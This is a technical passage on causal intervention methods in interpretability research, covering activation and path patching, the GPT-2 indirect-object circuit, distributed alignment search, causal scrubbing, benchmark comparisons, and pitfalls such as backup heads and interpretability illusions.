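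A stricter control used the same fitting procedure with scrambled labels, much as Hewitt and Liang did for probes:

R = |effect of the scrambled direction| / |effect of the hint direction|

The result could pass only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for R was below 0.5. It failed because the scrambled directions reproduced 61–76% of the effect. With only the random directions as a control, the result would have counted as a success.

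Two other models also failed. Llama-3.2-1B passed on one measure, but in that case the edits along the hint direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as those along the random ones. The difference in edit size alone could explain the larger effect.

The failures are weak evidence that explanations don't use the hint. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the hint was easiest to decode, which may not be the layer where the model uses it, and edited only one direction at one position. The expert's sentence also remained in the prompt, so the model could still use it while explaining. Even a successful test would have been ambiguous, because changing the option the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer.

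## How do interventions test for a mechanism?

Interventions on a network differ in what they substitute for the original activation and in how much of the remaining computation they hold fixed. These choices determine what a positive result shows.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. If the behaviour gets worse, it depended on that output, but the output itself may not depend on the input. Suppose an attention head adds 10 to some number on every input, and a later layer has learned to subtract 10. Setting the head's output to zero leaves the later layer's result 10 too low and may make the answer wrong, although the head carries no information about the input.

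Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of inputs. In the example the average is 10, so the ablation correctly changes nothing. It removes only what varies across the chosen inputs. But the average can be a value the network never computes. If a head writes +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, its average is about 0, and later layers may respond to a 0 in ways they never would to real text.

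Resampling ablation instead replaces the component's output with its output on a different input, chosen at random. The replacement is therefore a value the component produces on a real input, but it may not fit with the other activations in the run.

In all three versions, researchers compare some measure of the behaviour with and without the replacement. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, call the difference the indirect effect:

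indirect effect = measure in the normal run − measure with the component replaced

If the replacement has a large effect, then for inputs like those tested, the behaviour depends on what the replacement removed. The effect can be small even when the component contributes to the behaviour, because another component may do the same job.

### Activation patching

Activation patching uses a second prompt, chosen to differ from the first in one respect. The explainer *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs:

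1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the clean prompt) and save its activations. The model predicts "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" (the corrupted prompt). It predicts "Rome".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the clean run. The network recomputes everything that depends on this activation, and everything else stays as it was.

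Researchers usually measure the result by the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives to a token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so the measure here is logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"). Suppose it is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted prompt and 2.0 after patching. Then the patch restores

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 75%

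of the effect. This does not mean that the component does 75% of the work. A second component might restore 75% by itself too, and the shares don't have to add up to 100%.

The result also depends on the measure. If we count only these two words, the three logit differences correspond to probabilities of 0.95, 0.27 and 0.88 for "Paris", and the same patch restores about 90% of the effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends the logit difference because most effects of patching add up in logits, while probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. According to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the logit difference can also reveal components that make the right answer less likely.

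Researchers can patch in either direction. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation it replaces was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Two tiny networks show why the results can differ. In each network, components A and B are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted one.

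| The network answers "Paris" if | Clean A in the corrupted run | Corrupted A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A or B is on | "Paris" returns, so A is sufficient | "Paris" stays, so A is not necessary |
| A and B are both on | "Rome" stays, so A is not sufficient | "Paris" disappears, so A is necessary |

A researcher who patches in only one direction would miss A in one of these networks, although A is part of the mechanism in both.

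Both results hold only for the chosen pair of prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" are both completed with a landmark's location. A component that detects this kind of prompt has about the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, even if the model can't answer without it. Similarly, an activation is sufficient to restore "Paris" only because the corrupted run already supplies everything the two prompts share. With "The Eiffel Tower is made of" as the corrupted prompt, the same method would pick out different components.

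The same test works for a whole circuit. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical reasoning in language models, ran models on altered prompts while freezing all attention heads at their activations from the original prompts. It then unfroze only the heads in the proposed circuit. The logit difference moved close to its value in a normal run on the altered prompts, so among the attention heads, those in the circuit were nearly sufficient to produce the change.

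### Path patching

A head can affect the output directly or by changing what later heads do. Suppose head A raises the logit difference by 1 directly and by another 2 through head B. Ordinary patching of A measures the total effect of 3. To isolate the direct effect, a researcher has to change A while holding B's output at its original value.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to measure the direct effect of an attention head on a later component, the receiver. They first run the model on the original input and on a new input, saving the activations from both. In a third run, on the original input, they give the sending head its activation from the new input, hold every other head at its activation from the original input, and record the input the receiver gets. In a fourth run, also on the original input, they replace only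 the receiver's input with the recorded one and measure the model's output. The MLPs between the sender and receiver are recomputed in the third run, so a "direct" effect can pass through MLPs but not through other attention heads.

A positive result shows that the connection between these two components matters, which is more specific than showing that each of them matters. Researchers can assemble a circuit by repeating the test backwards from the output.

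### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule solves the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other. Across 100,000 sentences built from templates, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56.

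The circuit they found contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Link the second "John" to the first and pass on the first one's position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Do the same using the previous token heads' output |
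| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from the subject, "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Mostly take over the name movers' job when those are missing |

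Wang and colleagues began at the output and tested each head's direct path to the logits. When they replaced a head's activation with its activation on a sentence containing three unrelated names, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them raised the logit difference and put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. To test whether these heads copy names, they simulated full attention to a name. That name was among the head's top five tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

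Attention patterns suggested what the heads might do, and further experiments tested these ideas. For example, patching the paths into the name movers' queries led to the S-inhibition heads. These heads could be passing on which name to avoid or which position to avoid, and in ordinary sentences the name to avoid is in the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote sentences that changed only the name or only the position, and patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those. With a random name in the original position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the original name but the position reversed, it fell to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. Both signals matter, but position matters more. The same kind of test separated a from b in the toy network.

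They then tested the whole circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it, using averages over the sentences with three unrelated names. All the original sentences repeat a name, so averages over them would have preserved that information. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit.

A circuit C is faithful to a model M if the difference in their performance, |F(M) − F(C)|, is small. Here the difference was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. But this test can miss redundant parts. If a model contains two copies of a circuit and needs only one, either copy is faithful by itself. GPT-2 has such redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suspect dropout is the cause, since training with parts randomly switched off favors having spare ones.

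Completeness requires that the circuit and the model also respond alike to damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. The number of possible sets is far too large to test them all. For random sets and for whole groups of heads, the difference was small. But a search that picked heads one at a time to make the difference as large as possible found sets where it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. By this test the circuit is clearly incomplete.

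Minimality requires that every head in the circuit does something. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads such that, once K has been removed, also removing v noticeably changes F(C). Every head passed, but removing some of them changed F(C) by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came closer to the model's performance than the full circuit did, with a difference of 0.1. But it failed the completeness test much more easily, on random sets and whole groups of heads. If Wang and colleagues had relied on faithfulness alone, they would have preferred the worse explanation.

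The circuit also helped Wang and colleagues find inputs that mislead the model. Since the circuit works by detecting a repeated name, they added a sentence that repeats the recipient's name. For example, they put "Mary had a good day" between the sentence that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John gives away a bottle of milk. The model then preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John". This is good evidence that duplication matters, but they concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

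Their account leaves out the MLPs. Removing any one MLP except the first did little damage, but removing all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task. The account also covers only one small model and a narrow set of sentences. Within those limits, the evidence for the main path through the circuit is strong, because each step is supported by several experiments that could have come out differently.

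### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Patching shows that a component matters but doesn't show which variable it represents. To test that, researchers write down a simple model of the computation and check whether the network responds to matching interventions in the same way. The intervention on the network is called an interchange intervention. It is activation patching in which researchers use the simple model to predict the result.

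The Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get S1, then adds the third. For the input [1, 3, 5], S1 is 4 and the output is 9. For [4, 5, 6], S1 is 9 and the output is 15. Running this simple model on [1, 3, 5] with S1 set to 9 gives 9 + 5 = 14.

The researcher then picks a hidden unit that she thinks holds S1, runs the network on [1, 3, 5], and replaces the unit's value with the one it had on [4, 5, 6]. An output of 14 would support the hypothesis. An output of 9 would mean that the unit made no difference in this run, and 15 would suggest that it holds the full sum. This test is more demanding than checking whether the output changes at all, because the hypothesis predicts a specific new output.

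The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if such predictions hold for every input and every matching intervention. Let τ be the translation from the network's states to values of the simple model's variables. Then

τ(network after an intervention) = simple model after the translated intervention

In practice the match is rarely perfect, and nobody can test every case. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested pairs on which the network's output after the swap equals the simple model's:

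IIA = pairs with matching outputs / all tested pairs

A high IIA supports the claim that this part of the network plays the role of this variable, for pairs like those tested. The choice of pairs can inflate the score. If the swap should leave the output unchanged in 80% of pairs, swapping nothing scores 80%. *PLOT* (2026) therefore uses separate test sets for pairs where the variable should change and pairs where it should stay the same. An average can also hide inputs on which the explanation fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) links two inputs when a swap works in both directions, then looks for groups of linked inputs to find where the simple model applies.

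### Distributed alignment search

An interchange intervention requires someone to decide what to swap, and the variable may not sit in any single unit. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1. The network should answer yes only if both are 1. It computes

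h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

and answers yes if h1 + h2 is above 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs.

Suppose a researcher thinks that h1 holds p. She runs the network on p = 0, q = 1, where the activation is (−0.34, 0.94), and replaces h1 with its value from p = 1, q = 1, where the activation is (0.60, 1.28). If h1 held p, the answer should change to yes. But the activation is now (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, and the answer stays no.

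The network does hold p, but in a direction that mixes both units. It computes the hidden layer by rotating the inputs 20 degrees, so rotating back recovers p and q exactly. In general, to swap only the part of an activation that lies along a direction w of length 1, one computes

new h = h_base + (w · h_source − w · h_base) w

With w = (0.94, 0.34), the value w · h is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second. The new activation is (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). Its entries add up to 1.88, and the answer changes to yes.

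Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training a rotation of the activation while the network's weights stay fixed. The rotation starts out random. For many pairs of inputs, DAS swaps the chosen dimensions, rotates back, runs the rest of the network, and compares the output with the one the simple model predicts. It then uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until the outputs match as often as possible. Whereas a probe is trained to predict the variable, DAS searches for directions that change the output as the variable would. The researcher has to choose how many dimensions to swap, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns this number too.

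Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. They found directions for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with an IIA of 100%. They also reached 100% with a language model that decides, for example, whether "dog" implies "mammal". But the language model's apparent variable for the relation was really a combination of two variables, one for each word. They needed a further analysis to discover this, because the perfect IIA had not distinguished between the two possibilities.

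### Causal scrubbing

An explanation of a network's behaviour implies that some changes to its activations won't affect that behaviour. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests this. The researcher states what information each part of the network carries, then replaces each part's activation with its activation on a random input for which that information is the same. For parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, the replacement can come from any input. If the explanation is right, the network's behaviour should stay the same when all these replacements are made at once.

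In the toy network that refuses messages, for example, h1 holds a (whether the message asks for something dangerous), which agrees with b (whether it mentions a weapon) in 90% of messages. The correct hypothesis is that h1 holds a and h2 doesn't affect the output. To test it, we can replace h1 with its value from any message with the same a, and h2 with its value from any message. The output never changes, as the hypothesis predicts.

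Now suppose the analyst believes that h1 holds b. She replaces h1 with its value from a random message with the same b. Given b, a has its usual value 90% of the time, so the two messages agree on a in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, and the output changes in the other 18%. Replacing h1 completely at random preserves the output half the time, so her hypothesis recovers (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 64% of the behaviour. The correct hypothesis recovers 100%, though 64% may look respectable for a partial explanation.

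A good result means that the stated information is enough to preserve the behaviour across the data. As with the other methods, the result depends on the data. If a and b agreed in every message, both hypotheses would score 100%. Redwood Research applied the test to an algorithmic model that checks whether parentheses balance, and to induction in a small language model, where the results led the team to refine their explanation.

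Geiger (2025) brings patching, path patching, causal scrubbing and DAS into one mathematical framework, as different uses of causal abstraction. This makes their assumptions easier to compare, but it doesn't establish which method will find the right parts of a real network.

### Which methods find circuits best

Comparing methods is hard because, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out, there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer. One solution is to build a network around a known program. The transformers in InterpBench, for example, were trained to carry out a program's steps in chosen components. Another solution is to use real models and measure how well each proposed circuit reproduces their behaviour.

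Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use both. Their benchmark covers name completion, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, on four language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They score a circuit C of the network N by a ratio like the one for a single patch:

f = (m(C) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(N) − m(empty circuit))

Here m is the logit difference. They compute f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarise the results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f across sizes, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance between f and 1, so lower is better. The two can disagree when a circuit leaves out components like the negative name movers. Such a circuit may reach f = 1.4, which improves its CPR but worsens its CMD, because the circuit behaves differently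 from the model.

Patching each connection separately takes one run per connection. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a derivative:

estimated effect = (activation on the other prompt − activation now) · ∂m/∂activation

The estimate can be poor when the output changes nonlinearly, for the same reason that gradient saliency maps can mislead. A better version averages the derivative over several steps between the two prompts, as Integrated Gradients does. The table gives CMD scores for real models, and its last column gives the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one in a network with a known circuit. Higher is better in that column.

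| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, averaged derivative | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

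Averaging the derivative gave the best results overall. Surprisingly, exact patching did worse than its approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they could run exact patching on fewer examples, and the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together.

The information flow routes method only reads activations, and it includes a connection when one component's output closely resembles another's input. On real models, it usually beat random scores but did much worse than methods that estimate the effects of interventions. But on the network with a known circuit, it did about as well as those methods, so a readable signal can sometimes find the right connections.

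In 2025, a public competition invited researchers to improve on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from averaging the scores of several methods and from discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples. But no method scored best on both CPR and CMD. The two metrics disagreed more sharply in *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which compared a new method that accounts for interactions between components with a rival on twelve combinations of model and task. The rival had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the model's logit difference. Summed over the twelve combinations, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for the new method and 1.0 for the rival, compared with 12 for perfect circuits.

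### Which methods find variables best

The other half of MIB tests whether a method can find a given variable. The figures below are IIA percentages, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to choose which neurons or SAE features to swap.

| What they swapped | Position of the right answer, Gemma 2 | Country of a city, Gemma 2 | Carried digit in addition, Llama 3.1 |
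|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 77 (93) | 57 (67) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 53 (65) | 47 (58) |
| Selected SAE features | 51 (65) | 49 (56) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 44 (77) | 49 (57) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best in most tests, partly because, unlike an SAE, it learns its directions specifically for the variable being tested. Comparing SAE features with neurons is fairer to SAEs, since both were selected with the same kind of mask, but SAE features still did no better than neurons.

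Some of these scores are stronger evidence than others. In the task about which country a city is in, half of the swaps should leave the output unchanged, so swapping nothing would score about 50%. DAS's average of 57% is therefore weak evidence, although its best layer does better. For addition, the simple model carries a one when the last digits add up to ten or more. Results on Gemma 2 were at chance, and those on Llama 3.1 were only slightly encouraging. Mueller and colleagues conclude that these models may not have a variable for the carried one, or may store it in a form that no set of directions captures. This is one of the more useful results in the benchmark because it shows that a plausible explanation can fail the test.

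Small differences in score between methods are weak evidence that one is better. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that MIB's scores for locating variables come from single training runs. When it repeated one of its own experiments three times, it found a spread of about 0.9 points.

How a benchmark scores an intervention can matter more. CausalGym, an earlier benchmark of grammatical tasks, gives higher scores to methods that change the output more. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that DAS typically scored two to three times as high on CausalGym as swapping the whole activation, although DAS transfers only part of that activation. The paper attributes the difference to DAS's training objective, which rewards larger effects. MIB scores only whether the output is correct, so a larger effect doesn't raise the score once the output is correct.

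The only team that entered this part of the 2025 competition added non-linear functions to DAS, which raised the average score for the country variable in Llama 3.1 from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables that the network doesn't have.

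## Why can a successful intervention point to the wrong mechanism?

An intervention shows how a network behaves after someone has changed it. Researchers use the result to infer how the unchanged network works, and that inference can be wrong even if they run the experiment correctly. The network may compensate for the change, or the change may affect the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. The result may also depend on a detail of the method, or fit several mechanisms equally well.

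### When other parts take over

Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer. When a researcher ablates it, later components add 1.4 more than before, so the logit falls by only 0.6. The ablation therefore understates the head's normal contribution by 70%. If the later components had restored the full 2.0, the researcher might have concluded that the head does nothing.

Wang and colleagues saw this when they removed the name mover heads from GPT-2. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla language model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they computed how much its output adds directly to the logit of the token the model predicts. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts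 and measured how far that logit fell.

For most prompts and layers, the ablation had the smaller effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that rely on it. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. They named this the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

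Some of the compensation comes from late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the token the model is about to predict and lower it less when an ablation has already reduced it. In the example above, the 1.4 could consist of 0.9 from another head, the only backup in the ordinary sense, and 0.5 from MLPs that now subtract 0.5 instead of 1.0.

In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The paper also reports that compensation explains 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes at layer 23 of 32, which doesn't mean that the model restored 92% of what it had lost. Almost all of the response at that layer came from the MLPs, so this result is weak evidence that one attention layer replaces another.

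Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes backup behaviour in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favour networks that can work without them.

They also use a small formula to show why a null result is hard to interpret. Let x be a component that normally equals the input u, and let the output be x plus a correction from a later component:

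- with erasure, the correction is always −x
- with backup, the correction is 0 if x = u, and u otherwise

Setting x to 0 leaves the output unchanged in both cases, even though x normally supplies the entire output with backup and never affects it with erasure, where the output is always 0. Ablating x alone therefore cannot distinguish a component that never matters from one that has a perfect substitute. Removing both x and the correction can distinguish them, because the output then stays at 0 with erasure but falls from u to 0 with backup.

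Path patching would not distinguish the two cases, because it holds the later components at their original values and so measures only the direct effect of x, which is the same in both. In the opening example, it would find the head's full direct contribution of 2.0. The 0.6 correctly describes what happens when the head is deleted, but it is the wrong number for explaining how the model normally reaches its prediction. It is less clear how often single heads have backups, since McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, in one model and on one kind of prompt.

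### When an intervention opens a dormant path

An intervention can miss a part that matters because another part backs it up, and it can also give credit to a part that doesn't matter. Suppose a layer has two units, x1 and x2, and output y = x2. The first unit holds a feature f, which is 1 or −1, but nothing uses it. The second unit is 0 on every input, so y is always 0.

A researcher now swaps the part of the activation that lies along w = (1, 1)/√2, as distributed alignment search (DAS) would. Her source input has f = 1 and the activation (1, 0). Her base input has f = −1 and the activation (−1, 0). The values along w are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so

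new h = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 1, or from 0 to −1 if she swaps in the other direction. The network seems to store f along w and use it to set the output. But if she replaces the whole activation with (1, 0), the output stays at 0.

The direction w combines two unrelated properties. It correlates with the feature because it includes x1, and it affects the output because it includes x2. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call a direction like x1 disconnected, because changing it never affects the output, and a direction like x2 dormant, because it could affect the output but hardly varies on real inputs.

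Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. The S-inhibition heads send the name mover heads a signal about which position to avoid. The layer 8 MLP sits between these two groups of heads and seems to contribute little. The researchers used DAS to find a direction in this MLP's hidden units that appeared to carry the position and, for comparison, another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They then patched each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 0% the patch has no effect, and above 100% the model on average prefers the wrong name.

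| What they replaced | Hidden units of the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the disconnected part is whatever the name movers' queries cannot read. Removing the disconnected part made little difference to the effect in the residual stream but eliminated most of it in the MLP. Replacing the MLP's whole activation even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP had learned.

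They expect such directions in most MLPs that sit unused between two components that communicate. The residual stream carries the signal both past the MLP and into it, so some of the MLP's hidden units will correlate with the signal. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers back, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on its output. These dimensions almost certainly contain a direction that correlates with the signal, and another direction in the hidden activation can almost certainly write whatever the later heads read. The argument is persuasive but partly theoretical, and they demonstrated the effect on only two tasks.

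### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the disconnected part is a bad test. They apply it to an example from the original paper, a network with three hidden units that copies its input:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3 = x

Makelov and colleagues regard h3 as the unit that carries the signal. When x is 1, patching in h3 from an input of 5 changes the output to 5, as it should. But h3's direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output because raising h3 by 0.8 and lowering h2 by 0.4 cancel out. Without this part, the direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the same patch changes the output only to 1.8. The test of removing the disconnected part therefore eliminates 80% of the effect of a direction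 that both sides consider faithful.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the experimental evidence. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would take as a failure to find the variable. Their own search gave similar results, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They add that the logit difference can change by a large percentage when the model's probabilities barely change. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves. In a further experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of prompts. Such a direction only has to make the model repeat the other prompt's answer, and it may not work on any other pair.

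The objection to the test is correct, so the fact that a direction's disconnected part matters is not enough reason to reject the direction. The objection to training on one pair does not apply to the name task, because Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates. Their defence of the percentage measure is reasonable for that task, because GPT-2 usually scores the right name much higher than the wrong one, and several components that each remove half of this gap could together change the answer.

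The comparison with the whole activation is harder to explain away, but one could reply that the MLP contains two variables that cancel out. In the two-unit example, patching along (1, −1)/√2 moves the output from 0 to −1, exactly undoing the effect of patching along (1, 1)/√2. This description is consistent with the algebra. Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely because it would apply to nearly every MLP on such a path, including those with random weights. That seems right, though it is a plausibility argument and not a proof. Both groups locate the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and find very little reason to locate it in the MLP.

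### Finding a fact and editing it

If researchers know which layer holds a fact, it seems natural to edit the fact there. ROME, a method from 2022, relies on this idea. It changes the output weights W of one MLP layer to

W′ = W + ab^T

and chooses the vectors a and b so that the layer's response to a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", leads the model to a new answer, such as "Rome". To choose the layer, the developers of ROME used causal tracing. This is a form of activation patching that adds random noise to the subject's word vectors and then restores the original activations at a few layers. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle, or 0.001 with noise. The tracing effect of a group of layers is the share of this loss that restoring them makes good.

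Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where edits work. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and edited them with ROME at various layers. They scored each edit by the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. At layer 6, the usual choice, the average score was 99%, although tracing placed many of the facts in quite different layers. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of editing it there was −0.13, and for most other layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

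These last figures make tracing look worse than they should, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left few differences between facts for tracing to explain. The results with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, are better evidence. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

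Hase and colleagues suggest that layers build up information about a fact gradually, and that a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They show that for many layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction of the MLP's hidden units. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention had almost no effect, with every score below 0.001. ROME may therefore add a new path through an MLP, whether or not the MLP held the fact before.

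This doesn't matter to someone who just wants to change the model's answer, but it is a problem for researchers who find a location, edit the model there, and treat the edit's success as confirmation. Such researchers would also have to show that the same edit works less well elsewhere. Hase and colleagues stress that the result doesn't refute causal tracing. Tracing may correctly show where the model carries a fact, even if the best place to change that fact is somewhere else.

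### Activations the network never produces

In the two-unit example, the swap created the activation (0, 1), although x2 is 0 on every input. Similarly, in GPT-2, the MLP's output hardly differed between the two orders of names before the patch, but afterwards it differed strongly and in the opposite direction.

Using values from real inputs lowers this risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose units A and B always hold the same value, either 1 or −1, and the output is

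y = B + (A − B)²/2

On every real input the last term is zero, so y = B. Suppose a researcher copies A = 1 into a run where both units are −1. The output becomes −1 + 4/2 = 1, the same as in the source run, so A seems to determine the output. Each value comes from a real input, but no real input produces A = 1 and B = −1 together. She could have noticed the problem by patching in the other direction, because copying A = −1 into a run where both units are 1 gives 1 + 4/2 = 3, which the network never outputs on a real input.

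Rejecting every intervention that produces an unusual activation would be too strict. In the network that copies its input, changing h3 alone gives (x, 0, x′), which no input produces, yet both sides accept this patch. Researchers intervene partly to separate things that normally occur together. Sometimes they can do this with unusual inputs, as the analyst of the refusal network did with messages where a and b differ. But if two units have the same value on every possible input, only an unusual activation can separate them. It is then worth checking how far the edited values lie outside their normal range, and whether the reverse patch gives a sensible result.

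The type of ablation also matters. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that ablating with zeros or random noise can take a model far from its usual activations, while ablating with averages or values from other prompts keeps it closer. Causal tracing uses noise. Tracing predicted editing success best when Hase and colleagues edited GPT-J to give the right answer to a prompt with the same kind of noise, and they attribute the link to the noise. Tracing explained only about 3% of the variance in editing success even then, but the link suggests that tracing may partly measure how a model handles noised prompts.

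### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for completing names achieved 87% of GPT-2's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes to the method, and the score ranged from below 0% to above 100%. These are some of the choices that affected it:

- **What to ablate.** Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads outside the circuit. Ablating only the connections outside it gave much higher scores.
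- **What to replace it with.** Activations from single prompts gave lower scores than averages. With averages, the score rose with the number of prompts in the average.
- **Where in the sentence.** Ablating at every word gave lower scores than sparing the positions where the circuit says a head is active.
- **Which sentences.** The score depended on which of the two names came first.

The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/2.5 = 100%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, in which high and low values can cancel out. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model well on average but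 poorly on many individual sentences. A few sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the model's logit difference was close to zero.

Some of these choices have a right answer. If a hypothesis names particular connections and word positions, the test should ablate everything else. For the name circuit, this version of the test gave a median well over 100%, which suggests that something outside the circuit normally reduces the preference for the right name.

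Other choices in designing an intervention also change what it tests. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come directly from a program, so they knew exactly how it works. At each position, it outputs the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection carries each token's position to an attention head. This information is the same for all inputs of the same length, so replacing it with the value from another input of that length changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. If the value is set to zero instead, the connection seems essential, because the head loses the position information.

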